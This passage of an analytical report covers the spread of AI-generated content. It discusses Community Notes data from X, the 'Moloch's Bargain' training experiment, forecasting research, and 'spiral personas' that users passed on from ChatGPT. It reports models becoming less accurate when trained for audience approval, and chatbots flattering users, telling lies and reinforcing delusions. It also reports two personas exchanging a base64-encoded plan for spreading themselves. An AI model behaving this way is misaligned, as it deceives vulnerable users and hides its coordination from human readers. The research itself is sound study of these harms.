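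| | Difference for AI-made posts, raw averages | Difference after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |
| Views | +40.2% | +12.3% |

The differences remained when the researchers used only Gemma's high-confidence labels, but they aren't large. In the same regression, posts with an image got 30% more reposts than posts with no media, and posts with a video got 46% more. Drolsbach and colleagues describe AI-made misinformation as "significantly more likely to go viral", but they measured a higher average repost count. They did not reconstruct who reposted from whom, so their figures can't separate broadcasting from person-to-person spread.

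Reposts per view are the nearest measure of *p* in these data. AI-made posts averaged 1,621 reposts and 2.80 million views, or about 580 reposts per million views. The others averaged 1,387 reposts and 2.00 million views, or about 690 per million. A person who saw an AI-made post was therefore, if anything, less likely to repost it. The adjusted figures instead show about 3% more reposts per view for AI-made posts (1.159/1.123). On either calculation, most of the AI-made posts' advantage in reposts coincides with more views. It is hard to tell whether the views or the reposts came first, because each repost also brings new views.

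### Likes and replies

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) studied a wider set of posts in *The Synthetic Media Shift*. Their dataset, CONVEX, has 66,135 note-post pairs about images and 86,131 about videos. The notes run from January 2021 to January 2026 and include many that X never displayed. The researchers used keywords and Gemma 3 to sort the posts into miscaptioned media (a real picture with a false story attached), edited media and AI-generated media. When they checked 600 pairs by hand, they agreed with 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the category. AI-generated media made up 16.3% of the image pairs and 12.8% of the video pairs. The number of these pairs grew quickly, often after the release of a new generator.

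Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its reposts, likes and replies together put it in the top 1% for its month. They then divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts:

$$V = \frac{P(\text{category} \mid \text{viral})}{P(\text{category})}.$$

This ratio averaged 1.56 for AI-generated images and 1.25 for AI-generated videos, compared with 0.91 for miscaptioned images and 0.97 for miscaptioned videos. If AI-generated images were 16% of all image posts in a month, a ratio of 1.56 would make them about 25% of the viral ones. The researchers did not adjust for account size.

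Likes dominate a total of this kind. The posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had about seven likes for every repost, so a "viral" post in CONVEX is mostly a much-liked one. Chrysidis and colleagues therefore also built an index of how people reacted,

$$E = z_{\text{reposts}} + z_{\text{replies}} - 2z_{\text{likes}},$$

in which each *z* measures how far a post was above or below that month's average, on a logarithmic scale. Miscaptioned posts scored consistently higher than AI-generated ones, for both images and videos. Relative to other posts, AI-generated media gained mainly likes, while miscaptioned media drew more replies and reposts, perhaps because people argued about them.

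The index adds reposts to replies, so it can't show whether AI-generated posts lacked reposts or replies. The raw averages from Drolsbach and colleagues suggest that reposts were part of the shortfall, since AI-made posts averaged 48% more likes but only 17% more reposts. Likes still contribute to spread indirectly, because ranking algorithms promote posts that get them, but a like alone doesn't mean that someone has taken up an idea and will pass it on.

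### Selection bias in flagged posts

A post usually needs a lot of attention before anyone writes a note on it. Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026), in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, found that posts with notes had 2,646 reposts on average, counting a post once for each note. Posts for which users had requested a note averaged 5,284. Most cascades on Twitter are tiny, so these posts spread unusually widely. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that X displays no note on 91% of the posts for which someone has proposed one. Drolsbach and colleagues included only posts with a displayed note, while CONVEX also includes posts whose proposed notes were never displayed.

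The filters can create a difference in average reposts where none exists. Counts of reposts have a heavy tail, which a Pareto distribution often approximates. In that distribution, the average of all posts above a threshold *t* is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Y > t] = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\,t,$$

where *α* > 1 describes how quickly the tail thins out. The average is proportional to the threshold. Now suppose that AI-made and other false posts spread equally well, but contributors ignore an AI-made post until it has 116 reposts and any other false post until it has 100. The flagged AI-made posts will then average 16% more reposts, which is the whole of the gap that Drolsbach and colleagues found.

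The thresholds could plausibly differ, since contributors might ignore a small, silly AI picture but act on a small post with dangerous health advice. AI-generated media in CONVEX did take longer to receive a first note, with a median of 11.7 hours for AI-generated images and 9.4 hours for miscaptioned ones. But the bias could also run the other way. If obvious fakes are easy to write notes about, contributors may flag them while the posts are still small, which would hide part of a real advantage. Controlling for topic and harmfulness helps only as far as they explain which posts contributors choose to note.

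Vosoughi and colleagues dealt with this problem by checking stories that fact-checkers had missed. Neither study of AI-made posts has a comparable sample, and one would be harder to build now. AI images that nobody recognises get no note identifying them, so the convincing ones are probably missing from the AI group or counted with the non-AI posts. This could make AI-made misinformation look less believable than it is. Automated detectors can't reliably find the missing images. Chrysidis and colleagues found that one specialised detector, RINE, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, even though human contributors had recognised all of them.

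The notes also affect the spread they help to measure. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found that posts spread less once they have a note. AI-made posts get their notes later, so they have more time to spread without one. This probably explains only a little of the difference, because most sharing happens before a note appears. *Needs More Ratings* estimates that roughly 80% of engagement comes before that point.

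### Belief, posters and the ranking algorithm

Even an unbiased sample would not show whether anyone believed the posts. Someone who likes a fake picture of the pope with a rainbow flag, one of the examples in CONVEX, may only find it funny. In the regressions by Drolsbach and colleagues, posts with medium believability got about 22% fewer likes and 11% fewer reposts than posts with low believability, so people evidently share a lot that they have little reason to believe. Readers may also see a correction well before the official note. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), an analysis of 1,841 misleading posts, the first comment disputing the post appeared after a median of six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for a note.

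Neither study isolates what the model contributed, which is the more serious gap for a safety test of AI models. A person thought of the idea, wrote a prompt, chose one image out of perhaps dozens and decided when to post it. People who are good at getting attention may have taken up image generators early, and controls for followers and account age can't capture that skill. AI-made posts also came from many accounts, with 1.44 flagged posts per author, which leaves little room to compare the same person's posts with and without AI. Both studies pool the output of many generators, so they can't be used to compare models.

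The ranking algorithm is another possible cause. In the regressions, verified accounts got almost 90% more views than similar unverified accounts, but about 40% fewer reposts. Drolsbach and colleagues suggest that X's algorithm was showing verified users' posts to more people. If the algorithm also favours bright, entertaining pictures, AI-made posts will get more views on X than on a platform that ranks posts by date. To separate these causes, a researcher could take some material, preferably harmless, and have the same accounts post AI-made or human-made versions of it at random.

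### Training a model to please an audience

The model's own contribution is easier to study in a simulation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training a model to write what an audience prefers affects its accuracy. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

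The model wrote competing posts for each of 1,024 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different biographies, who commented on two posts and chose one. In one method, the researchers trained the model to reproduce the post that most readers had chosen and the reasoning it had written beforehand. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments, which might teach it why a post had won. The other two tasks worked the same way. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

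El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new articles. After the second kind of training, the simulated readers preferred the Qwen model's posts to the original model's 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the texts against their sources. The table gives the share of texts it flagged for problems before and after this training.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
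|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. The largest relative increase was 188.6%, for Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. Some of these errors were small. For example, one article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

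The exception is important because it comes from the task closest to real misinformation. Llama's posts became both more popular with the simulated readers and more accurate, so posts evidently did not have to be false to please this audience. El and Zou also did not test whether readers chose Qwen's posts because of the false claims. Qwen may have learned a more vivid and specific style, and small models often get details wrong when they add them.

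The results also depended on who the simulated readers were. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more comparisons, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric increased by 18% and 19% on average across both models and training methods. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. In social media posts, it rose by 77% for Qwen with the second training method but fell by 12% with the first, and it fell for Llama with both. Developers who each ran a different version of the experiment could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

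El and Zou compared the simulation with real people only for sales pitches. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that a simulated audience can predict which of two product descriptions people will like. El and Zou acknowledge that the result may not carry over to news, where real readers know things that the article doesn't mention and may punish a post for containing made-up claims. Their check of GPT-4o's labels was also small. For disinformation in social media posts, the labels matched human judgement in 18 of 20 cases, so labelling errors could be large compared with the increase of about three percentage points.

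The simulated readers also only chose between two posts and never passed one on. This tests something close to adoption, but not retransmission or retention. A post that wins such a comparison could still fail to spread past its first recipients, as some payloads did in the mind virus experiments.

Developers' safeguards against this kind of training are uneven. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task, but they met no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

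## Whether anyone can predict what will catch on

A developer trying to predict before release whether a model's output will spread has only the output to go on. Nobody has posted it yet, so the poster's followers, the first reposts and the ranking algorithm's response are all unknown. Record companies and film studios have much the same problem, and their experts routinely fail to predict hits.

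### The same songs in parallel worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts built an online music market, usually called Music Lab, for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants picked songs to hear, rated them and could then download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

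In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned the people who saw download counts to eight "worlds", and a ninth world showed no counts. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and each world counted only its own downloads. In experiment 1 the songs appeared in a random order, and in experiment 2 the worlds with counts listed the most downloaded songs first.

This design repeats the same test in eight worlds where listeners see download counts. A song's share of downloads in the world without counts measures how much people like it when they choose independently. If its share differs widely between the other worlds, the song itself can't be the reason, because it is the same in each and the listeners are similar.

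Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song has nearly everything. For unpredictability, they took the average difference in a song's share between all pairs of worlds,

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\binom{W}{2}} \sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|,$$

where *m*ᵢⱼ is the share of song *i* in world *j* and *W* is the number of worlds. A song with 2%, 6% and 1% of downloads in three worlds has differences of 4, 1 and 5 points, so its unpredictability is about 3.3 points. The researchers averaged this over all 48 songs. For comparison, they split the participants in the world without counts into random halves 1,000 times and measured the difference between the halves.

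All the worlds with download counts were more unequal than the world without them, and success was less predictable. Both effects were larger in experiment 2, probably in part because people tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could rank almost anywhere. The best songs were the least predictable when success was measured by share of downloads.

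Quality still affected which songs succeeded. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd astray*, ran a similar market with 12,207 participants and showed some of them inverted download counts, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but songs with high appeal eventually recovered. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, reanalysed the original Music Lab data and found that in 15 of the 16 worlds, downloads followed independent taste more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. A forecaster who knew exactly how much people liked each song would therefore have done better than chance but still missed many of the winners.

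### Before posting and after the first reposts

Prediction is further complicated in real networks because some people have far larger audiences than others. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many retweets a link would get, using 852 million tweets from February 2015. They used only information that existed before the tweet. Many other researchers had watched the start of a process and predicted the rest, which Martin and colleagues call "peeking". For example, predicting a film's total takings from its opening weekend can be accurate, and it helps a studio decide how much more to spend on advertising, but it doesn't help the studio decide which film to make.

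They scored their forecasts with *R*² (unrelated to the reproduction number *R*), the share of the variation in cascade size that a forecast explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{forecast})^2}{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{average})^2}.$$

A forecaster who gives the overall average every time scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

| What the forecasting model used | *R*² |
|---|---|
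| Content: website, subject, topic, time, spam score | Close to 0 |
| Content and the link's past retweets | Below 0.05 |
| The poster's followers, activity and account age | Almost 0.2 |
| The same, plus the poster's past retweets | 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data |

The poster's past retweets alone predicted how far a post would spread almost as well as all the features combined. This counts against forecasting from content, but the test also put content at a disadvantage. None of the content features measured how well a headline was written. The accounts ranged from people with a handful of followers to one with 76 million, and differences that large would hide almost any effect of wording.

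More than half of the variation remained unexplained, so Martin and colleagues asked how well a perfect forecaster could do. They simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million accounts. The forecaster knew who had started each cascade and the exact reproduction number of the idea. When every idea had the same reproduction number, between 0.2 and 0.3, the limit on *R*² was 0.93. All of that came from knowing who had started the cascade, since the ideas didn't differ. When the reproduction number averaged 0.2 but varied by 15% between ideas, the limit fell to 0.60, probably because catchier ideas have larger and more erratic cascades. Small errors in the forecaster's estimate of the reproduction number also lowered *R*² sharply. With a reproduction number of 0.3 for every idea, *R*² dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error grew from 20% to 30%.

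These limits come from a simple model in which every exposure has the same chance of success, and a more realistic model would give different numbers. But no developer could estimate a reproduction number to within 20% by reading a post.

Peeking works much better. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, took 150,572 photos that people had reshared at least five times on Facebook and predicted whether each would reach ten reshares. They chose doubling because it makes the test fair. If cascade sizes follow a power law with exponent *α*, the median final size of cascades that have reached *k* reshares is

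$$2^{1/(\alpha-1)}\,k,$$

which is 2*k* when *α* is 2, close to the value on Facebook. About half of the cascades therefore double, and guessing is right 50% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues predicted correctly 79.5% of the time using all their features, and 78.0% of the time using only the timing of the first five reshares. Predictions from the content of the photo and caption alone were right only 55.8% of the time, and those from the caption's emotional tone were no better than guessing.

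Facebook also provided a natural version of Music Lab, because different people often upload the same photo. Cheng and colleagues found 983 sets of identical photos, and one or a few copies in a set typically got most of the reshares. Given ten copies of one photo and a short early part of each cascade, their model picked the copy that would spread furthest 49.7% of the time. Guessing from the photo alone would have been right 10% of the time.

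### A near-perfect score on Reddit

In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) studied how AI-generated images spread on Reddit. They collected 5,660 posts from five communities, including r/conspiracy and r/politics, and grouped them into 1,804 cascades of reposted images. They report an AUC of 0.83 for predicting which posts would go viral and 0.998 for predicting the spread of whole cascades. These scores look surprisingly high given the findings above.

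AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen viral item higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.998 would mean that the model ranks only one in 500 such pairs wrongly.

The figure for single posts comes from the title and the image, both of which exist before posting, so it is at least the right kind of forecast. Chauhan and colleagues called a post viral if it was in the top 20% on the index

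$$\frac{\text{upvotes} + \text{comments}}{\text{age in hours} + 1}.$$

The index was meant to capture an early burst of attention, but the posts were more than three and a half years old on average, so it is closer to lifetime attention divided by age. The model was right for 87% of posts, while calling every post ordinary would have been right for 80%. The data also had about three posts per cascade, so copies of one image may have been in both the training and test data, which would inflate the score.

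The cascade figure is not a forecast, because it uses information that did not exist when the first post went up. The researchers described each cascade's content by averaging the text and image features of all its posts, including later reposts. The strongest predictors were the numbers of posts in the cascade that their classifiers had flagged as misinformation or as AI-generated. Only a cascade of at least 27 posts can contain 27 flagged posts, so these counts partly reveal how large the cascade became.

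The model predicted structural virality, which tends to grow with the number of posts, especially in this dataset. When Reddit had no record of where a repost came from, the researchers linked it to the post just before it in time, which turned separate uploads into a long chain. The model could therefore score well by estimating the size of a finished cascade. It scored 0.957 with content features alone and 0.995 with diffusion features alone, but both scores have this flaw.

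The paper also found that cascades with both misinformation and AI-generated images averaged 27 posts, compared with 2.3 for cascades with neither, but a longer cascade has more chances to pick up both labels. Single posts with only the AI label had the lowest average score, at 1,809, compared with 6,321 for unlabelled posts. Drolsbach and colleagues found the opposite on X, where AI-made posts had a modest advantage.

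In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025) give a better estimate of how well content predicts virality. They trained their models on memes posted between 21 March and 15 May 2025 and tested them on memes from the following two weeks, using only information available at the time of each forecast. Models using only content reached an AUC of 0.67.

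| What the model predicted | Information used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a Facebook photo doubles its reshares | Content only | 0.58 |
| The same | Content, people and the first five reshares | 0.88 |
| Whether a Reddit meme goes viral | Content only | 0.67 |
| The same | Content, community and two hours of activity | 0.95 |
| Whether a Reddit image post is in the top 20% | Title and image | 0.83 |
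| The spread of a Reddit image cascade | Features of the finished cascade | 0.998 |

Even an AUC of 0.95 can be less useful than it sounds, because fewer than 5% of the memes went viral. Out of 1,000 memes, a model that catches 80% of the viral ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag about 38 viral memes and 95 ordinary ones, so most of its alarms would be false. Dogan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes false alarms into account. Guessing would score about 0.05. A model using content alone scored 0.13, and the full model scored 0.43 after half an hour of activity and 0.80 after seven hours.

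Early activity may be less informative for false stories. In *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025), the AUC for identifying the top 5% of stories rose from 0.69 after one tweet to 0.91 after ten for real news, but fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for fake news.

### Language models as forecasters

Most of these content features are crude compared with what a language model can extract from a text, and newer models might detect patterns that the older methods missed. They would not have to predict well to outperform people. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, human forecasts of which posts would be popular were barely better than guessing.

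The best test material comes from Upworthy, a news site that ran 32,487 randomised headline tests between 2013 and 2015. Each test showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. The site and period were also the same, so the poster's fame can't mask the effect of the wording.

In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) showed models 2,892 pairs of these headlines and asked which one in each pair had won.

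| Forecaster | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, when asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, when asked | 72.1% |
| A simple classifier trained on earlier tests | About 75% |
| A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on earlier clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on earlier clicks | 86.5% |

Training on real clicks therefore mattered much more than model size. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached only 71.2% when shown the ten most similar solved pairs before each question. The untrained models also misjudged what readers click on. Qwen3-8B tended to choose headlines with a question mark, which actually got fewer clicks. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted that question marks would lower clicks but underestimated by how much.

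The 86.5% applies only to pairs with a statistically clear winner, and a third of the tests had no such pair. Tests had a little over four headlines on average, and the trained model picked the best one 46% of the time. Accuracy also depended on the behaviour being predicted. On 200 new short videos, a trained model shown frames from them identified which of two had more likes per view 78% of the time, compared with 58% for Sonnet, but neither model was much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch.

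These tests also cover only the first steps of spread, because they measure clicks and likes rather than reposts. A reader who clicks on a headline has seen the article but may never mention it to anyone.

Asking a model to play an audience doesn't obviously help it predict what will catch on. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, used 188 Upworthy headline tests with a clear winner to compare a panel of ten invented readers with a plain request to rate each headline as a generic reader. With GPT-4.1, the panel picked the winner 42.0% of the time and the generic reader 61.7%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 39.1% and 54.8%. The panel did better in a less controlled comparison on Reddit posts, so the result may not hold everywhere. The headline results are still a reason to be careful with simulated readers like those El and Zou used to train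 and test their models.

The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) studied 417 Upworthy tests that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. According to Jung and An's summary, the language model's uncorrected answers recovered only 39% of the real effect on clicks.

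These simulated readers could not see each other's choices, but in Music Lab, seeing other people's choices was what made hits hard to predict. Hashemi and colleagues reran the Music Lab experiment with 13 language models. Each model played 12,960 agents with different personas, who read the lyrics of new songs and recommended the ones they liked. When agents could see earlier recommendations, their choices shifted away from those made independently. This shift was about nine times as large as the one in people when songs were listed in random order, and four times as large when popular songs were listed first.

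The more capable models followed the crowd less. When popular songs were shown first, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. But the models' populations did not reliably drift back towards independent taste as the human ones had. The comparison with people is rough because the models read lyrics instead of listening to music. Still, a developer who used such a population to forecast human sharing could easily mistake the agents' herding for a property of the content.

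The advantage of good content also shrinks once posts come from different accounts at different times. *The Single-File Test* (2026) tracked social media posts that showed web pages written by language models. Technical measures of the pages did not predict how many views a post got on X in its first 24 hours. The best advance predictor was the account's earlier performance.

### Averages and individual hits

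Forecasts of averages are far more accurate than forecasts of single posts. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study in which a model predicted average cascade sizes with an *R*² of about 0.98 but individual cascade sizes with an *R*² of 0.34.

The branching model shows how both can be true. Suppose that the number of new hosts each host produces follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events. The average cascade size is still 1/(1 − *R*), and the standard deviation is

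$$\sqrt{\frac{R}{(1-R)^3}}.$$

At *R* = 0.8, the average cascade has 5 people, with a standard deviation of 10. About 45% of these ideas never get past the first person, while a few reach a hundred or more. All are equally catchy, so knowing *R* exactly would not help anyone pick out the successes. But the average size of 10,000 such cascades has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so these ideas are easy to distinguish from a batch with *R* = 0.75, whose average is 4.

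Real cascades vary more in size, because people's audiences differ so much. Cheng and colleagues measured a power-law exponent of about 2.1 for the largest cascades on Facebook. An ideal power law with that exponent has infinite variance, and using a hundred times as many posts would reduce the typical error in the average by only about a third. One enormous hit can therefore determine which of two batches of posts has the higher average.

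The fraction of posts that reach a given number of reshares is much steadier. In the same data, 11% of the photos posted by companies, celebrities and other public pages reached 100 reshares. In a sample of 10,000 independent photos, chance would typically move that figure by about 0.3 percentage points. With enough posts from comparable accounts, a developer could therefore tell whether one model's posts reach a given number of reshares more often than another's, but could not predict which posts will.

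## Spiral personas: chatbot characters passed on by their users

In spring 2025, some people who had long conversations with ChatGPT began reporting that it had "awakened" as a character with a name and a mission. Some of them then posted texts designed to produce similar characters in other people's chatbots. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, tracked these users on Reddit and called the characters spiral personas, because their messages kept returning to spirals, recursion and the self-awareness of machines. Most cases began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

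Lopez found almost no such cases from before January 2025, a few over the next three months and a sudden rise at the start of April. The rise came before the late-April update that made GPT-4o extremely flattering, which many people blame for it. It also came slightly before 10 April, when ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats, though users said the memory contributed. Lopez mainly suspects an update on 27 March, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

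### How a persona travels

First, the persona appears. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a prompt from the internet. But CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), Lopez's follow-up, reports that personas usually seemed to appear without one.

Users then bonded with their personas. They typically introduced the persona on Reddit with a few words of their own and a long manifesto that ChatGPT had written in the persona's voice. They called the user and persona together a "dyad", and many described the relationship as romantic. They gradually posted less about their earlier interests.

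A project comes next, such as a website, a discussion group, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Many projects also involved seeds or spores. A seed is a prompt that elicits a persona of this general kind in someone else's chat. A spore is a record of one particular persona that lets the persona resume in a new chat or on another company's model. Most spores were for the user's own use, but some users spread theirs widely. Users moved personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

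By June and July, some accounts were posting almost only chatbot text. Users also copied replies back and forth so that two personas could "talk". One of these exchanges switched to base64, a standard encoding that few people can read by eye. Lopez decoded it and found a plan for spreading the behaviour, with three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two articles a week on Medium. The plan also required new recruits to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report the results, but its existence doesn't show that anyone followed it.

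Some messages consisted of emojis and alchemical symbols that other AIs could supposedly read. Lopez gave one of them to several models without any context. Most found similar themes, such as freedom of thought and the need for community, but Kimi K2 read it as practical advice about protecting human imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning in it. Lopez concluded that the symbols conveyed some meaning, but with rather poor fidelity. Spores written in plain language presumably preserve much more of their meaning.

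Many users eventually stopped, most often after the chatbot told them too blatant a lie. Lopez presents the stages as a sequence from April to August 2025, but their timing and order varied a lot between users.

### What 115 Reddit accounts can show

Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, and recorded 115 cases by hand. From these she guessed that there were between 2,000 and a few tens of thousands of cases. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives a later estimate of about 10,000 at one point in 2025. Lopez put ChatGPT's daily users at about 190 million, so 10,000 cases would be about one in 19,000 daily users.

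The true number could be very different, because the sample contains only people who posted in public. One commenter on Lopez's post pointed out that most people write little or nothing online. If that were also true of people with spiral personas, a million or more people could have had one. Lopez's range is more plausible if the personas lead quiet users to post often. About 30% of the accounts looked newly created, which fits that explanation, but a new account could also belong to someone who already had another.

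The sample also can't give a transmission probability, because Reddit shows only the successes, not how many people saw a seed and ignored it. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and about half of them produced something like a spiral persona. But a seed spreads only if a person pastes it and a model responds, and this test covers only the model's response.

The human steps are probably much harder. Lopez first called projects "a very consistent development", but the follow-up found them in only about 30% of cases. Suppose one reader in 1,000 pastes a seed (an invented figure), half of the attempts work, and 30% of the new users post one seed each. A reader's chance of posting another seed is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.00015, so each seed needs about 6,700 readers to produce one new seed. Many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, according to *A Religion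 With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), which retells a report in The Verge.

It is therefore possible that GPT-4o was mostly broadcasting. If a model starts *s* cases without any seed, and each case leads to *R* others on average, the total when *R* is below 1 is

$$\frac{s}{1-R},$$

and a fraction *R* of all cases come from other users. With 10,000 cases and an *R* of 0.2, for instance, 8,000 would have started on their own. Nobody has measured *R* here. Lopez does think that GPT-4o was almost the only model to produce these personas unprompted, and she noticed users complaining that others had stolen their insights, which suggests that many people had arrived at the same themes separately.

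A test on another model supports this. TechRepublic reports that Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the wave began. The model evidently already had the potential for this behaviour, and a seed might do little more than trigger it. One commenter on her post compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold while passing on very little information. In cultural evolution terms, the spiral persona would be an attractor. Mystical themes also come up when models talk to each other, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found talk of resonance, persistence and convergence in their laboratory payloads.

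Lopez lists heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness or neurodivergence, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors of involvement with spiral personas. But she had no comparison group, and forums about awakened machines would attract people interested in mysticism anyway.

### Parasite, flattery or genre

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when the relationship harms the user and the persona's behaviour helps to perpetuate it. The term doesn't imply intent, just as it doesn't for biological parasites. She believes that most spiral personas meet the definition, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs. She also describes cases that seemed harmless, and says the effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one.

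It is still unknown how many users were harmed. In *Spiralware* (2026), Tom Pollak, who studies AI-associated delusions, regards the severe cases as the extreme end of a much wider range of experiences, many of them benign or even valuable. Lopez treats psychosis as a related but separate problem. One commenter described a months-long episode in which he hardly ate, felt invincible and broke an arm without feeling pain. He first insisted that this was a new kind of trance, then accepted other commenters' view that it closely resembled mania.

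Later research has focused on these severe cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations. In one, a user presented articles and other people's accounts as evidence against AI sentience, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger. In another, the user asked the chatbot to play a prophet and help write mystical texts, and later came to see the chatbot as a being from those texts. The chatbot seems to have led the first user into a delusion, but the second user introduced the mysticism.

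Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed people who reported losing touch with reality after using chatbots. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured how far models encourage or resist delusional thinking in 56 conversations of 20 turns, and compared the chat apps people use with the programming interface researchers usually test. Studies like these can help establish harm, but they cover single users or single conversations, so they can't show how often one case leads to another.

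A simpler explanation than parasitism is that chatbots flatter people and some people like mysticism. A study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, as summarised by United Nations University, found that 11 leading models affirmed users about 50% more often than humans did in the same situations. Lopez also saw a few personas that opposed spiralism, and these seemed to mirror their users' views. But if flattery is so widespread, it can't by itself explain why most of the cases started with one model, or why the theme was spirals.

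Asking the chatbot doesn't help. One user confronted ChatGPT after Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged ChatGPT's claims, and ChatGPT replied that it had only been trying to please. Lopez points out that this answer could be flattery too.

The personas could also be a genre that models continue because they recognise it and people continue because they enjoy it. Gizmodo quotes Rolling Stone's judgement that the groups' special terms serve as "atmospheric texture" and have no consistent meaning. One commenter had posted a similar passage from Meta's Llama 2 in September 2023, before the wave began. Another commenter fed two models the output of a program that strings New Age phrases together, and both replied with more mysticism. Word-by-word scrambles of two occult books did not have this effect. A model may therefore need only a reasonably coherent sample of the genre to continue it.

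This explains the model's behavior better than the users' behavior. The commenter nostalgebraist found the texts intensely boring and doubted that people were posting them for their literary qualities. More likely, he argued, they believed the texts came from a new kind of mind in distress and posted them out of a misguided wish to help it. He compared Lopez's account to describing Christianity as an odd sort of text that infects people and makes them build churches, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. A theory of spread can't predict which ideas will spread unless it specifies which features of an idea lead people to pass it on.

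A second commenter preferred to leave beliefs out of the explanation, because personas that claim to be sentient will spread better whether or not the claim is true. Nostalgebraist replied that this is already a theory about what people find moving. Lopez agreed that most users take the ideas at least somewhat seriously and act from altruism and curiosity, but added that the chatbot had given them an inflated sense of their own importance. Others thought it more likely that the chatbot had reinforced a sense the users already had. Lopez also argued that an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel wonderful about it, so the users' motives don't affect whether the persona is a parasite.

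That defence of the word "parasite" is fair, but it doesn't address the point about prediction. Heylighen's formula for memes had the same gap.

### Predictions from parasitology

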